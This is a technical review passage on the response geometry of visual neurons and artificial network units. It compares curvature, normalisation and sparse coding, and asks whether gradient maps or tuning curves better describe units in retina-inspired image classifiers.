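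For a smooth unit, the curvature comes from the second derivatives. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives at some input, let $g$ be the length of the gradient there, and let $v$ be a perpendicular direction of length 1. A small step $\beta$ along $v$ changes the response by about $\tfrac12 \beta^2\, v^\top H v$. To stay on the contour, the input must also move along the gradient by

$$\alpha \approx -\frac{v^\top H v}{2g}\,\beta^2$$

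When the gradient points away from the origin, a positive $\alpha$ means that the contour bends outward. Just above zero, $\alpha$ is 0 for A and B, about $-0.35\beta^2$ for C and about $0.71\beta^2$ for D. B's contour bends only at its corners, so measuring curvature at a single point can miss the bending in a unit built from rectifiers. To detect it, an experimenter has to follow the contour far enough to reach a corner.

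Contours can also come in separate pieces. At a response of 0.5, C's contour has two pieces, one crossing the diagonal at about (0.29, 0.29) and the other at about (1.71, 1.71). An experimenter who followed the nearer piece would never reach the other or find out that the response peaks between them. Wang and Ponce (2022) therefore describe two ways to characterise the contours of visual neurons: tracking how the pieces connect from one response level to another, and analysing the shape of each piece.

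### Thresholds and saturation

The mildest difference between units with the same filter $w$ is in the curve that relates $w \cdot x$ to the response. One unit might compute $\max(0,\ w \cdot x - \theta)$, which is zero when $w \cdot x$ is below the threshold $\theta$, and another might compute the sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$, which levels off for strong inputs. Both have straight contours perpendicular to the filter, so they rank inputs in the same order wherever both responses are changing. First-layer units in ordinary rectifier networks are of this kind, and Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells are close to it.

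The contours are sure to be straight only if the unit sums its inputs before applying a nonlinear function. If it applies the function to each input before summing, as in $r = \sum_i g(x_i)$, its contours can curve. B has this form, with the rectifier as $g$. The input (1, −1), a patch that is half light and half dark, therefore excites B, although the two halves cancel in a linear sum.

Some cells in the retina combine inputs nonlinearly across space. The abstract of *The spatial structure of a nonlinear receptive field* lists this among the properties that standard receptive-field mapping captures poorly, and the paper gives it as part of the reason that existing models of ganglion cells, the retina's output cells, fail on new stimuli. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, identify two nonlinear mechanisms earlier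 in the pathway, in the outer retina. They find that these mechanisms contribute significantly to responses to natural stimuli, so the problem is not limited to artificial test patterns.

Horwitz and Hass (2012), in *Nonlinear analysis of macaque V1 color tuning reveals cardinal directions*, traced surfaces of equal response by recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of awake monkeys. An automated system adjusted coloured stimuli to find ones that affected the eye's three types of cone differently but evoked the same response. According to Paiton and colleagues, the models in that work apply a nonlinear function to each input before summing, which makes them equivalent to a two-layer network. Stacked layers of ordinary filters and rectifiers can therefore produce curved contours, although a single layer cannot.

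### Invariance

An invariant unit keeps responding when some property of the stimulus changes. The standard example is the energy model of a complex cell, $(w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2$. In the plane of its two filters, the contours are circles around the origin, so they curve inward in every direction. Moving along a circle changes the phase of a grating but not its contrast.

A linear-nonlinear unit with the filter $w_1$ can respond equally to a shifted grating only if the contrast increases to compensate. Its weighted sum falls in proportion to $\cos\varphi$ as the phase shifts by $\varphi$, so the contrast has to double for a shift of 60 degrees, and at 90 degrees no increase is enough. This trade-off between phase and contrast differs from phase invariance, which requires the response to stay the same when the phase varies at constant contrast.

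*Understanding neurons using response geometry* (2021) compares two units with the same preferred image, an edge-like pattern of light and dark bands. One unit has straight contours and the other has inward contours. Moving along the inward contour slides the bands sideways, while moving along the straight contour adds a shifted copy of the pattern to the original.

### Interactions and gates

An interaction is the part of the joint effect of two inputs that is not the sum of their separate effects. With zero as the baseline for both inputs, it is

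$$I(a,b) = r(a,b) - r(a,0) - r(0,b) + r(0,0)$$

At (1, 1) the interaction is 0 for A and B, −1 for C and 2 for D. At (1, −1) it is −1 for A and D, and 0 for B and C. B has no interaction anywhere, because its response is the sum of one function of $a$ and one function of $b$. A has interactions, even though a single filter and a rectifier describe it completely. Checking for interactions therefore tests whether a unit treats its inputs separately, while checking for curved contours tests whether one weighted sum is enough to describe its response.

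A gate is an interaction in which one input controls how much another can affect the response. For example, let

$$r = a \cdot \max(0, b)$$

A unit with the response $a\max(0, b)$ outputs 0 when $b$ is −1 and $2a$ when $b$ is 2. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, the fitted linear weight on $a$ is the average of $\max(0, b)$, or about 0.40. The fitted weight on $b$ is zero because raising $b$ above zero increases the response when $a$ is positive and decreases it when $a$ is negative, and these effects cancel on average. Someone who saw only the fitted weights would conclude that $b$ has no effect, even though the response is zero whenever $b$ is negative.

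The boundary detector that Voss and colleagues found in InceptionV1 has this general kind of interaction, since texture can excite or inhibit the detector depending on what surrounds the texture. Gated neurons in language models perform the multiplication by design.

### Suppression by other inputs

Many visual cells respond less to a good stimulus when another stimulus appears with it, even if the added stimulus has no effect alone. The usual model is divisive normalisation, in which the response of one filter is divided by a pooled measure of activity. In the form that Martinez-Garcia and colleagues use,

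$$r_k = \operatorname{sign}(y_k)\,\frac{|y_k|^\gamma}{\beta_k + \sum_j H_{kj}\,|y_j|^\gamma}$$

Here $y_k$ is the weighted sum from filter $k$, $\gamma$ is an exponent, $\beta_k$ is a constant that limits the response to weak stimuli, and $H_{kj}$ sets how strongly filter $j$ suppresses unit $k$.

With two perpendicular filters, $\gamma = 2$ and all the constants equal to 1, the first unit's response for positive $y_1$ is $y_1^2/(1 + y_1^2 + y_2^2)$. When $y_1 = 1$, the response is 0.50 at $y_2 = 0$, 0.33 at $y_2 = 1$ and 0.09 at $y_2 = 3$. When $y_1 = 0$, the response is 0 for every $y_2$, so showing the suppressive pattern alone does not reveal the suppression. Because $y_2$ enters only through its square, it has no weight in either the fitted filter for white Gaussian inputs or the gradient at $y_2 = 0$.

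The contour where the response is one half is $y_1^2 = 1 + y_2^2$, which bends outward. As $y_2$ rises from 0 to 3, $y_1$ has to rise from 1 to about 3.2 to keep the response at one half.

Goris, Simoncelli and Movshon (2015), in *Origin and Function of Tuning Diversity in Macaque Visual Cortex*, measured how neurons in visual areas V1 and V2 respond to mixtures of orientations. Their model combines filtering, suppression and a response nonlinearity, and explains the diversity of orientation selectivity by variation between neurons. If neurons differ in suppression as well as filtering, sorting them by filter alone will group together some neurons that respond differently to mixtures.

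Bertalmío, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for the intrinsically nonlinear nature of receptive fields in vision*, propose replacing the linear receptive field with a nonlinear one. They argue that a linear field has to change with the stimulus to predict responses in several visual phenomena, whereas their nonlinear field can stay constant. The nonlinear field would be an improvement if one set of parameters works across many stimuli, although we would lose the convenience of drawing the unit as a single filter.

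### Curved contours in sparse coding networks

Suppression can also arise through subtraction, as it does in sparse coding. A sparse coding network represents an image as a weighted sum of learned patterns, while keeping as few units active as possible. It chooses the responses $r_k$ to minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\Big\|x - \sum_k r_k w_k\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |r_k|$$

The first term measures how badly the patterns $w_k$ reconstruct the image $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for activity. Paiton and colleagues used a version in which the units inhibit each other until their responses settle. For nonnegative responses and patterns of length 1, the settled responses satisfy

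$$r_k = \max\Big(0,\ w_k \cdot x - \sum_{n \ne k} (w_k \cdot w_n)\, r_n - \lambda\Big)$$

Each unit starts with a weighted sum of the image, but active units with overlapping patterns inhibit it, so a change perpendicular to a unit's own weights can reduce its response. Suppose two units have $w_1 \cdot w_2 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. When the image is $w_1$, the first unit responds at 0.90 and the second is silent. Now add a pattern of length 1 that is perpendicular to $w_1$ but overlaps strongly with $w_2$. The first unit's weighted sum is still 1, but the second unit now responds at 1.09 and inhibits the first, reducing its response to 0.36.

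Golden and colleagues studied this geometry with low-dimensional synthetic data and high-dimensional natural scenes. They found that overcomplete sparse coding, which uses more units than input dimensions, can produce outward curvature. This curvature accounts for several effects that neuroscientists had often explained separately, including gain control and end-stopping, in which a cell responds less when a line extends too far. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) also derives effects of surrounding stimuli from sparse coding. But Golden and colleagues found that standard sparse coding does not produce inward curvature, so it doesn't explain complex cells.

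In *A geometric approach to sparse coding yields insight into nonlinear responses*, Vilanker, Golden and Field isolate the role of the penalty with a small demonstration. They trained a network on two-dimensional data with three underlying causes, so that it learned three patterns, and recorded its responses over a grid of inputs. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the response contours were nearly straight and all three units were active for almost every data point. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the contours curved and at most two units had substantial activity at any point. The curvature therefore reduces redundancy, because fewer units respond to the same input.

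### How much curvature, and in which directions

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature on a much larger scale in networks trained on natural images. They examined 600 planes for each of 100 randomly selected units. Every plane contained the unit's own weights and a perpendicular direction, which came from the weights of another unit in 300 planes and was random in the other 300. With 900 images per plane, this made 54 million image presentations for each level of overcompleteness.

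They fitted a quadratic to each contour and to the response as the image moved perpendicular to the unit's weights. Nearly all planes relevant to the data showed outward curvature, and it increased as the network became more overcomplete. Perpendicular changes therefore tended to weaken the response, as they do for D.

Field, in *Towards a unified geometry of non-linearities in visual neurons*, proposes that, for most neurons, the vast majority of dimensions are flat. This could be true even with curvature in nearly every plane. Suppose that, in a 256-pixel image, only 10 of the 255 directions perpendicular to a unit's weights have curvature, all of the same strength. A random perpendicular direction is a mixture of all 255, so its curvature would average 10/255, or about 4 per cent, of that strength. Many planes could then show slight curvature even though 245 of the 255 directions are flat.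 Planes chosen from other units' weights would show more curvature, because those are the directions in which units compete.

### Selectivity

*Selectivity, hyperselectivity, and the tuning of V1 neurons* (Vilankar and Field, 2017) distinguishes the stimulus that a unit responds to most from the unit's hyperselectivity, which is how quickly its response falls as the stimulus moves away from that optimum. Two units can share an optimum but differ in hyperselectivity, as A and D do along the diagonal.

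Paiton and colleagues trained three networks on one million natural image patches to test whether curvature makes units more selective. One network was linear, one had sigmoid units and one used sparse coding. Each had 768 units and 256 input pixels. All three learned filters with oriented stripes, but the sparse coding units were more sharply tuned to the orientation of gratings.

Sharp tuning to gratings is not enough to show that a unit has curved contours. Paiton and colleagues point out that a very elongated linear filter can also be sharply tuned for orientation. However, a linear unit will respond as strongly to a high-contrast pattern that matches its filter poorly as to a weaker pattern that matches well. They therefore ran a second test with 100,000 natural patches, comparing the sparse coding network with a linear network that had identical weights. For each unit, they counted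 the patches that produced at least half of its maximum response. The sparse coding units had fewer such patches, and these were closer in angle to the unit's weights.

This comparison shows that units with identical filters can select different images, but it doesn't show that curvature is the only reason. Sparse coding units also have a threshold. If a unit's output is its weighted sum minus $\lambda$, reaching half of the maximum output requires a weighted sum of half the maximum weighted sum plus $\lambda/2$. A threshold would therefore reduce the count even if the contours were straight. Comparing the sparse coding units with a rectified network that has the same weights and threshold, but no inhibition between units, would separate the two effects.

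Curvature can also make a measured filter point in the wrong direction. Vilankar and Field found that measuring a receptive field with spots or gratings systematically misestimates the optimal stimulus of units with curved contours. In a talk on Gabor limits and hyper-selectivity, they put the typical error at 40 degrees for networks with four times as many units as input dimensions. Two images at that angle have a cosine similarity of about 0.77, where 1 would mean the same pattern. In these networks, the filter omits the drop in response around the optimum and also gets the optimum wrong.

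### Robustness to adversarial changes

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an input to produce a large change in a network's output. Many attacks follow the gradient, so the shape of the contours predicts their path. For a linear-nonlinear unit, the gradient always points along the unit's filter, and an attack meant to increase the response adds more of the same pattern to any image. With outward curvature, the gradient also points toward the filter's axis. At (1, 0), for example, the gradient of A is (1, 1), but that of D is (1, 3), so an attack on D mostly increases the smaller input, which makes the two inputs more equal and the image more like the unit's filter.

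Paiton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits from MNIST and small greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary rectifier-type networks with networks whose first layer used sparse coding. The networks had the same number of trainable weights and similar accuracy. Paiton and colleagues also matched them on how well their confidence reflected their accuracy. For each of 10,000 test images, an attack changed the pixels until the network assigned 90 per cent confidence to a randomly chosen wrong category.

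The attacks needed larger changes to fool the sparse coding networks in all but one comparison. On MNIST, the changed images also looked more like the target digit, as expected from the geometry. The benefit was smaller for CIFAR-10 and for networks with more layers after the sparse coding layer, and the changes to the CIFAR-10 photographs were not clearly related to the target category.

The evidence for the predicted direction of the attacks is stronger than the evidence that curvature caused the extra robustness. The theory predicts which way a gradient-based attack will move, but Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly predict how large the change must be. The sparse coding layer also learned without category labels, whereas the ordinary networks learned to classify from the start, so some of the robustness could come from different first-layer weights. Paiton and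 colleagues expected the same geometry to constrain attacks that do not use gradients, but did not test any.

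## Gradient maps against tuning curves in image networks

Units A to D are small enough to analyse on paper. For a unit in a trained image classifier, a researcher can draw the gradient map, record the unit's responses to many stimuli and check whether the two descriptions agree. Two groups nearly made this comparison, on almost the same network. Lindsey and colleagues classified units mainly by their gradient maps and also measured responses in several ways. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) classified units by their responses and showed gradient maps for four of them.

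### A network with a narrow second layer

Lindsey and colleagues wanted to explain why the retina and the visual cortex have such different filters. The retina's output cells typically have centre-surround filters, in which light in a small central spot has one effect and light in the surrounding ring has the opposite effect. Most cells in V1 respond most strongly to a bar or an edge at a particular orientation. One possible reason for the difference is that the optic nerve has relatively few fibres, which limits how many separate signals can reach the brain.

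Lindsey and colleagues built this restriction into an image classifier. Its first two layers represent the retina, with 32 channels in the first layer and between 1 and 32 in the second. Up to four more convolutional layers, each with 32 channels, represent the brain's visual areas, and two final layers produce the classification. They trained ten copies of each version on greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide and show ten kinds of object.

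They then drew gradient maps at a blank image. With 32 channels in the second layer, most of its maps showed oriented stripes. With four channels or fewer, the second layer had centre-surround maps and the third layer had mostly oriented ones, the same order as in the retina and V1. First-layer maps had no clear structure, and maps from layers after the third had complicated shapes that were neither oriented nor round.

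To check these impressions, they measured how strongly each map preferred one orientation. They took the map's strongest response to any bar and divided it by the strongest response to a bar of the same width at right angles to the first. A perfectly round filter gives a ratio of 1. In networks with one channel in the second layer, the ratio averaged 1.56 for that layer, 3.05 for the third and 2.57 for the fourth, compared with 1.97 for filters made of random noise.

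This measure seems to describe the map rather than the unit, although the result resembles a tuning curve. Lindsey and colleagues also applied it to noise filters, which don't come from any unit, so the "responses" are presumably weighted sums computed from the filter itself. The ratios confirm the shapes of the maps but don't show whether the units prefer the same bars.

After retraining with divisive normalisation in every layer, the network again had centre-surround and oriented maps. Networks with normalisation therefore learn similar filters, but their units may respond differently. By the product rule, the part of the gradient that comes from suppression is proportional to the unit's response at the reference input. If a unit barely responds to a blank image, its gradient map at that image will hardly show the suppression, even if the suppression is strong for other images.

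### Linearity that the maps did not show

Lindsey and colleagues measured linearity separately, using ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights). For units in the second layer, they fitted a filter to responses to 8,000 images and used it to predict responses to another 2,000. They scored linearity as the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

The most linear units were in networks with one channel in the second layer and four convolutional layers after it. Lindsey and colleagues report their score as 0.9 of the variance explained, but if this is the correlation described in their methods section, the variance explained is about 0.81. The score fell as they removed later layers or added channels to the second layer. In networks with all 32 channels, depth had a less regular effect, and the score was highest with one later convolutional layer.

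The gradient maps did not show this change. Lindsey and colleagues report that the shapes of the maps did not depend qualitatively on the number of later layers, except when there were none. As the number of later layers rose from one to four, the second layer kept its centre-surround maps while its units became more linear. This is the best evidence in their paper that gradient maps can miss a difference in behaviour, although the comparison was made by eye and between groups of networks, not between pairs of units with matching maps.

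A low linearity score can have a fairly harmless cause, such as a higher threshold. For standard Gaussian inputs, a linear prediction explains 73 per cent of the variance of $\max(0, a)$ but only 37 per cent of the variance of $\max(0, a-1)$. Both are linear-nonlinear units with the same filter and differ only in their threshold.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore plotted actual against predicted responses for example units. If the only nonlinearity were the rectifier at a unit's output, the main errors would be negative predictions for images that leave the unit silent. Rectifiers in the first layer act before the second layer adds up its inputs, as in unit B, and would scatter the points around the line. The plots showed both kinds of error. Some of the lost linearity was therefore due to a threshold, which leaves the filter correct, and some was probably due to nonlinear summation, which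 a single filter cannot describe. (As the earlier example with $x_2 = x_1^2 - 1$ showed, regression on non-Gaussian images can also get the filter slightly wrong, which would add some scatter.)

The less linear units were better at separating object categories. Lindsey and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish pairs of categories from the second layer's responses. The classifiers did better when the network had fewer later layers, but linear reconstructions of the original image got worse. Within individual networks, too, more linear channels separated the categories less well, based on ten networks with four channels each. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the nonlinear part of the response also carries useful information.

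### Comparing maps with responses

The most direct comparison between maps and responses used a version of the network whose units did not share weights across positions. Lindsey and colleagues recorded the second-layer units' responses to 10,000 natural images, reduced these responses to 20 principal components (the main directions in which they varied) and plotted the units with t-SNE, which places points with similar data close together. The units formed two clusters, one of ON units, whose maps had light centres, and one of OFF units, whose maps had dark centres.

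The maps and the responses therefore agreed, but the test was easy. Units with opposite filters tend to respond in opposite ways to any image, even if they are perfectly linear, so almost any sensible description would separate ON from OFF units. A harder test would look for groups within the ON units, where the maps look alike. Lindsey and colleagues also judged the match by eye and do not report how many units fell into the wrong cluster.

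They used a different method to test whether units resembled simple or complex cells. They started from several images of random pixels and changed each by one step of gradient ascent, in the direction that increases the unit's response fastest. The change is proportional to the gradient at the starting image, so each image gives a gradient map at a different reference input. For a linear-nonlinear unit with a rising curve, all the maps look the same after rescaling, except where the gradient is zero.

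Lindsey and colleagues rescaled the maps to run from 0 to 1, then calculated how much the maps varied between starting images. The average standard deviation was 0.008 in the second layer, 0.015 in the third and 0.036 in the fourth. They concluded that most units in the third layer behaved like simple cells and most in the fourth like complex cells.

The variation in the fourth layer is good evidence that its units need more than one filter, which a single map at a blank image could not have shown. It is weaker evidence that they are complex cells, because the gradients of C and D also change with the input even though neither unit has the energy model's tolerance to phase. Measuring the fourth-layer units' responses to gratings at several phases would test for that tolerance directly.

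### Sorting units by gratings and hues

Harris and colleagues kept the architecture but trained it on colour images. They wanted to classify units automatically, because judging maps by eye is slow and open to dispute. Their method follows the physiologists' definition of opponency, which they had already applied in a shorter workshop paper, *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2019).

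They first recorded each unit's response to a black image, in which every pixel value is zero, and used it as the baseline. They then showed the network greyscale gratings with a range of orientations, stripe widths and phases. They classed a unit as spatially opponent if at least one grating raised its response above the baseline and another lowered it below. A unit was non-opponent if the gratings changed its response in only one direction, and unresponsive if they had no effect. They counted any difference from the baseline, however small.

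For colour, they used the same procedure with uniform patches at every whole-number hue from 0 to 359 degrees, all at full saturation and half lightness. A unit that was opponent for both gratings and hues counted as double opponent.

They trained 2,490 networks in nine settings. Eight settings had 300 networks each, with ten copies of every combination of six second-layer widths and five depths. The ninth, ImageNet, a larger and more difficult collection of photographs, had only three copies of each combination, or 90 networks.

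In the main setting, colour CIFAR-10, the narrow networks had a clear division of labour between layers:

- In the second layer, the vast majority of units were spatially opponent, and nearly all were colour opponent when there was only one channel.
- In the third layer, most units were spatially non-opponent, and colour opponency was also less common.
- In the fourth layer, colour opponency became more common again.

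In deeper networks with a wide second layer, the layers had similar proportions of spatially opponent units. Most colour-opponent units were also spatially opponent. Opponency usually rose in the second-to-last convolutional layer and dropped in the last.

Harris and colleagues also tested where opponency comes from. When they randomly shuffled the red, green and blue channels of the images, most colour opponency disappeared but spatial opponency remained. The colour labels therefore seem to reflect something the networks learn from consistent colour information.

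They also tested networks with random weights to find out whether opponency is learned. Untrained networks never had opponent units. Networks with random Gaussian weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as each layer of a trained network, had some opponent units and some unresponsive ones, but not the arrangement by layer. They concluded that training is responsible for opponency in their networks.

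The result for untrained networks may be weaker than it looks. Harris and colleagues appear to have classified units by their output after the rectifier, since they mention the value before the rectifier only for finding a unit's most inhibitory hue. If all the biases start at zero, which is common, every unit outputs zero for a black image. A rectifier's output can't fall below zero, so no unit could be opponent, whatever its filter. The Gaussian control is more informative because it produced opponent units but still lacked the arrangement by layer.

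### A surround without inhibition

Harris and colleagues use four units from the second layer of one network to show how gradient maps differ from responses. In the maps, units 1, 3 and 4 look like greyscale edge filters, while unit 2 looks like a centre-surround filter in red and blue, or perhaps magenta and cyan. The maps are noisy, and Harris and colleagues note that unit 1 could also be called centre-surround.

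The tuning curves give a different picture of unit 2. Units 1, 3 and 4 are double opponent, but unit 2 responds above the baseline to every grating and never crosses the baseline for any hue. It responds to a broad range of blues, with a distinct peak near 240 degrees (pure blue). Harris and colleagues suggest that "tuned to blue" may be a better description than "centre-surround", and argue that the gradient map gives no understanding of inhibition.

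This disagreement looks like evidence that unit 2 is nonlinear, but a perfectly linear unit can produce the same disagreement for gratings. Suppose that the gratings run from 0 for black to 1 for white. (Harris and colleagues do not state the range.) Along a row of pixels with positions $k$, a grating with frequency $f$ and phase $\varphi$ has the values

$$x_k = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos(2\pi f k + \varphi)$$

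The first half is a uniform grey, and the second half is a pattern of stripes that can be positive or negative. For a linear unit with weights $w_k$, define the filter's frequency response as $W(f) = \sum_k w_k e^{2\pi i f k}$. Its size, $|W(f)|$, measures how strongly the filter matches stripes of that frequency, and $W(0)$ is simply the sum of the weights. The response relative to black is then

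$$r(x) - r(\text{black}) = \tfrac12\Big[\,W(0) + |W(f)|\cos(\varphi + \theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ depends on the filter and the frequency but not on the phase of the grating. As the grating slides across the filter, the cosine runs from −1 to 1, so the extreme responses are

$$\tfrac12\big(W(0) \pm |W(f)|\big)$$

The two extremes have opposite signs only if $|W(f)|$ is larger than $|W(0)|$. A linear unit is therefore spatially opponent in this test only if at least one tested grating meets that condition. The same formula holds in two dimensions, where $f$ specifies both the orientation and the width of the stripes.

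The filter (−0.1, 1, 1, −0.1) has a positive centre and a negative surround. Its weights sum to 1.8, and $|W(f)|$ is below 1.8 at all nonzero frequencies. Its response to stripes that repeat every four pixels ranges from 0.12 to 1.68 above its response to black. No grating can lower its response below that to black, because the grey part of the grating always adds more than the stripes can take away. The filter (−1, 3, −1) has $W(0) = 1$ and $|W(f)| = 3$ for the same stripes, so its response runs from −1 to 2 relative to black. Only this second unit is opponent, although both are exactly linear and have an inhibitory surround.

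For filters of the form $(-s, 1, 1, -s)$, a grating can push the response below its level for a black image only if the surround is more than one-ninth as strong as the centre. If the surround is only slightly stronger than that, only very wide stripes have this effect, so the result also depends on which frequencies the experimenter tests.

How a map is drawn can also hide the difference. The later *Human Processes in Artificial Vision* (Harris, 2022) describes rescaling each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This removes the original zero point, so readers can no longer tell a weak positive weight from a negative one. The table compares three linear filters that produce the same picture and gives their responses to stripes that repeat every four pixels.

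| Filter | Picture after rescaling | $W(0)$ | Lowest response relative to black | Highest response relative to black | Opponent to gratings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 1, 1, 0.2) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2.4 | 0.63 | 1.77 | No |
| (−0.1, 1, 1, −0.1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1.8 | 0.12 | 1.68 | No |
| (−1, 1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 | Yes |

The first filter has no inhibition. The gradient distinguishes the three filters because its values are signed. If Harris and colleagues rescaled unit 2's map in this way, its apparent surround might be only a region of weaker excitation. The complaint that maps do not show inhibition is therefore partly about how people display gradients.

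A linear unit cannot explain the colour curve, however. For a uniform patch, only the sum of the weights in each colour channel matters. Call these sums $S_R$, $S_G$ and $S_B$. The response relative to black is

$$S_R R + S_G G + S_B B$$

where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the patch's red, green and blue values. For the response to peak at pure blue, adding red or green must reduce it, so $S_R$ and $S_G$ must be negative. But then pure red and pure green would push the response below black, and the unit would be colour opponent. Unit 2 peaks at blue and is not colour opponent, so it can't be purely linear.

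One rectifier is enough to solve the problem. Suppose that the three sums are −0.2, −0.3 and 1, and that the unit's weighted sum for a black image is zero. The response is then 1 for blue, 0.8 for magenta and 0.7 for cyan. Red, green and yellow have negative weighted sums, so the response to them is 0. The response peaks at blue but never falls below the baseline, because the baseline is 0, the rectifier's minimum output.

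Unit 2 may work in this way, judging by the image at which Harris and colleagues took the gradients. They used a uniform image with the value 0.01 rather than 0 (black) to make sure that each unit was active. If they recorded outputs after the rectifier, units 1, 3 and 4 must already have been active at 0, since their responses can fall below their response to black. In that case, only unit 2 could have needed the brighter image. If it did, its response to black was zero, and no stimulus could have made it opponent.

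The same mechanism can give two units identical gradient maps but different labels. For example, two units might both apply the filter (−1, 3, −1) followed by a rectifier, with a bias of 0.1 in the first and 0 in the second. At a uniform input of 0.01, both are active and have the gradient (−1, 3, −1). For a black image, the first responds at 0.1 and the second at 0. A grating can silence the first, lowering its response below this baseline, so it is opponent. The second is not, because its baseline is already zero and the rectifier keeps it from going lower.

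Harris and colleagues' results for unit 2 are therefore consistent with a single filter and a rectifier. The unit may still be more complicated, since it combines the outputs of an earlier layer of rectifiers, but the disagreement between its map and its labels is not evidence that it is. A better test for gratings would compare the unit's responses to a grating, a copy with light and dark swapped, and a white image. The two gratings add up to the white image, so a linear unit's responses to them must add up to its response to white, with all three measured relative to its response to black.

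With a black baseline, whether a linear unit counts as opponent depends on the balance between the filter's overall sum, $W(0)$, and its response to stripes. If the baseline is a uniform mid-grey instead, the $W(0)$ term disappears and the unit's extreme responses become $\pm\tfrac12|W(f)|$. Every linear unit that responds to any of the gratings would then be opponent, including all three in the table.

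### How often the two classifications disagree

The classifications disagree for Unit 2, but neither group reports how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues do not give individual units a response label to compare with the map's label, and Harris and colleagues give maps for only four units before moving on to whole populations.

Indirect evidence suggests that gradient maps and tuning curves could often conflict in the third layer. Lindsey and colleagues found mostly oriented maps in that layer of narrow networks, and Harris and colleagues describe filters of this kind as spatially opponent. Yet most third-layer units in Harris and colleagues' own narrow networks were non-opponent when tested with gratings. Colour does not explain this, because networks they trained on greyscale images had a similar distribution of spatial labels across the layers.

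The two groups trained separate networks, and Harris and colleagues added some regularisation and randomly shifted and flipped the training images, so this comparison can't be used to estimate how often the two methods disagree. It also doesn't show that the third layer is highly nonlinear. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the starting image, third-layer maps changed relatively little, as expected of units with one dominant filter. If many of these units are silent for a black image, a threshold would be enough to explain why their maps look opponent but their responses do not.

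The hue curves are better evidence of nonlinearity than the opponency labels. At full saturation and half lightness, one colour channel is at its maximum, another is at zero, and the third rises or falls in a straight line as the hue changes. A weighted sum of the channels is therefore made of straight segments that meet at red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. Its peak must be at one of these six hues, and applying an increasing function such as a rectifier does not move it. If a unit's response peaks at orange, between red and yellow, the unit cannot be a single filter followed by an increasing function.

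Harris and colleagues found that in networks with random weights, the most exciting hues lined up with the six corners. In trained networks with a wide second layer, some units responded most to hues between red and orange or between cyan and blue, and Harris and colleagues describe these units as highly nonlinear. Narrow networks mostly had peaks at the corners. This fits the regression results of Lindsey and colleagues, who also found that wider second layers were less linear.

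A further control suggests that the intermediate peaks come from the training images. When Harris and colleagues rotated every hue in these images by 90 degrees, the peak between red and orange moved by exactly 90 degrees, to green. The more common peaks at the corners moved to the corners closest to a 90-degree rotation, because a shift of exactly 90 degrees would have taken them off the corners.

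They also measured the second layer's sensitivity to hue by differentiating its total response with respect to hue. In networks with a narrow second layer and many later layers, sensitivity changed almost in a straight line between corners. In wide, shallow networks, it followed a complicated curve. This measure takes gradients at many coloured inputs instead of one blank image, so it can detect changes in behaviour that a single gradient map would miss.

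### The same tests in a larger network

The networks in these experiments were small, and those that Harris and colleagues trained on ImageNet were only 5 to 20 per cent accurate. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) therefore put the two "retina" layers in front of ResNet-50, a much deeper image classifier, and trained the whole network on ImageNet (*Anatomically Constrained ResNets Exhibit Opponent Receptive Fields; so What?*). Harris describes the experiments in more detail in the later thesis. The team trained 18 networks, three for each of six widths, and most classified images about as accurately as an ordinary ResNet-50.

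With one channel in the second layer, all the gradient maps were roughly centre-surround and covered only a small area. With 32 channels, the maps were smoother and larger, but some were also centre-surround, so the difference between narrow and wide networks was less obvious than in the maps of Lindsey and colleagues. The difference was clearer when Harris showed the networks a photograph. Units in the one-channel network mostly reproduced its brightness and edges, though two reversed light and dark. Units in the 32-channel network distorted the picture heavily and picked out edges between particular colours.

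On CIFAR-10, nearly all the second-layer units in one-channel networks were colour opponent, but none were in the one-channel ResNets. Harris suggests that a single channel is more useful for conveying brightness than colour when the images have such a wide range of colours.

A unit without colour opponency can still carry information about colour. For example, a linear unit with channel sums of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 gives 0.3 for red, 0.6 for green and 0.1 for blue, but its response never falls below its response to black. Harris generated images that the one-channel networks classified confidently as different fruits. The strawberries came out red and the lemons yellow, which confirmed that the networks used colour.

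To test for sensitivity to brightness, Harris showed the networks uniform greys from 0 to 1 and moved the baseline from black to mid-grey. The change was necessary because a uniform grey of brightness $L$ changes a linear unit's response by $L \cdot W(0)$ relative to black, which always has the same sign. Relative to mid-grey, the difference is $(L - \tfrac12)W(0)$, which changes sign at $L = \tfrac12$. Harris notes that any unit that fails this test must be partly nonlinear, which is true except for linear units whose weights sum to exactly zero, because they don't respond to uniform grey.

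Passing the test is much less informative. A unit whose response is $L^2$ passes, though nonlinear, because it responds more to white and less to black than to mid-grey. In the second layer of the narrowest networks, Harris found more units that were opponent for brightness but not for colour, and took this as evidence that their responses were more linear. This evidence is weak, because the test only detects whether a response falls on both sides of the baseline, and many nonlinear responses do.

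### Selectivity with a single filter

Lindsey and colleagues used their linearity results to suggest why retinas differ between species. Animals with less brain capacity for vision, such as mice, would benefit from a retina that extracts useful features, while primates can send a more faithful image to the brain for processing. Slapik (2025) follows up this idea in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity* by examining how selective the first stage of a network is.

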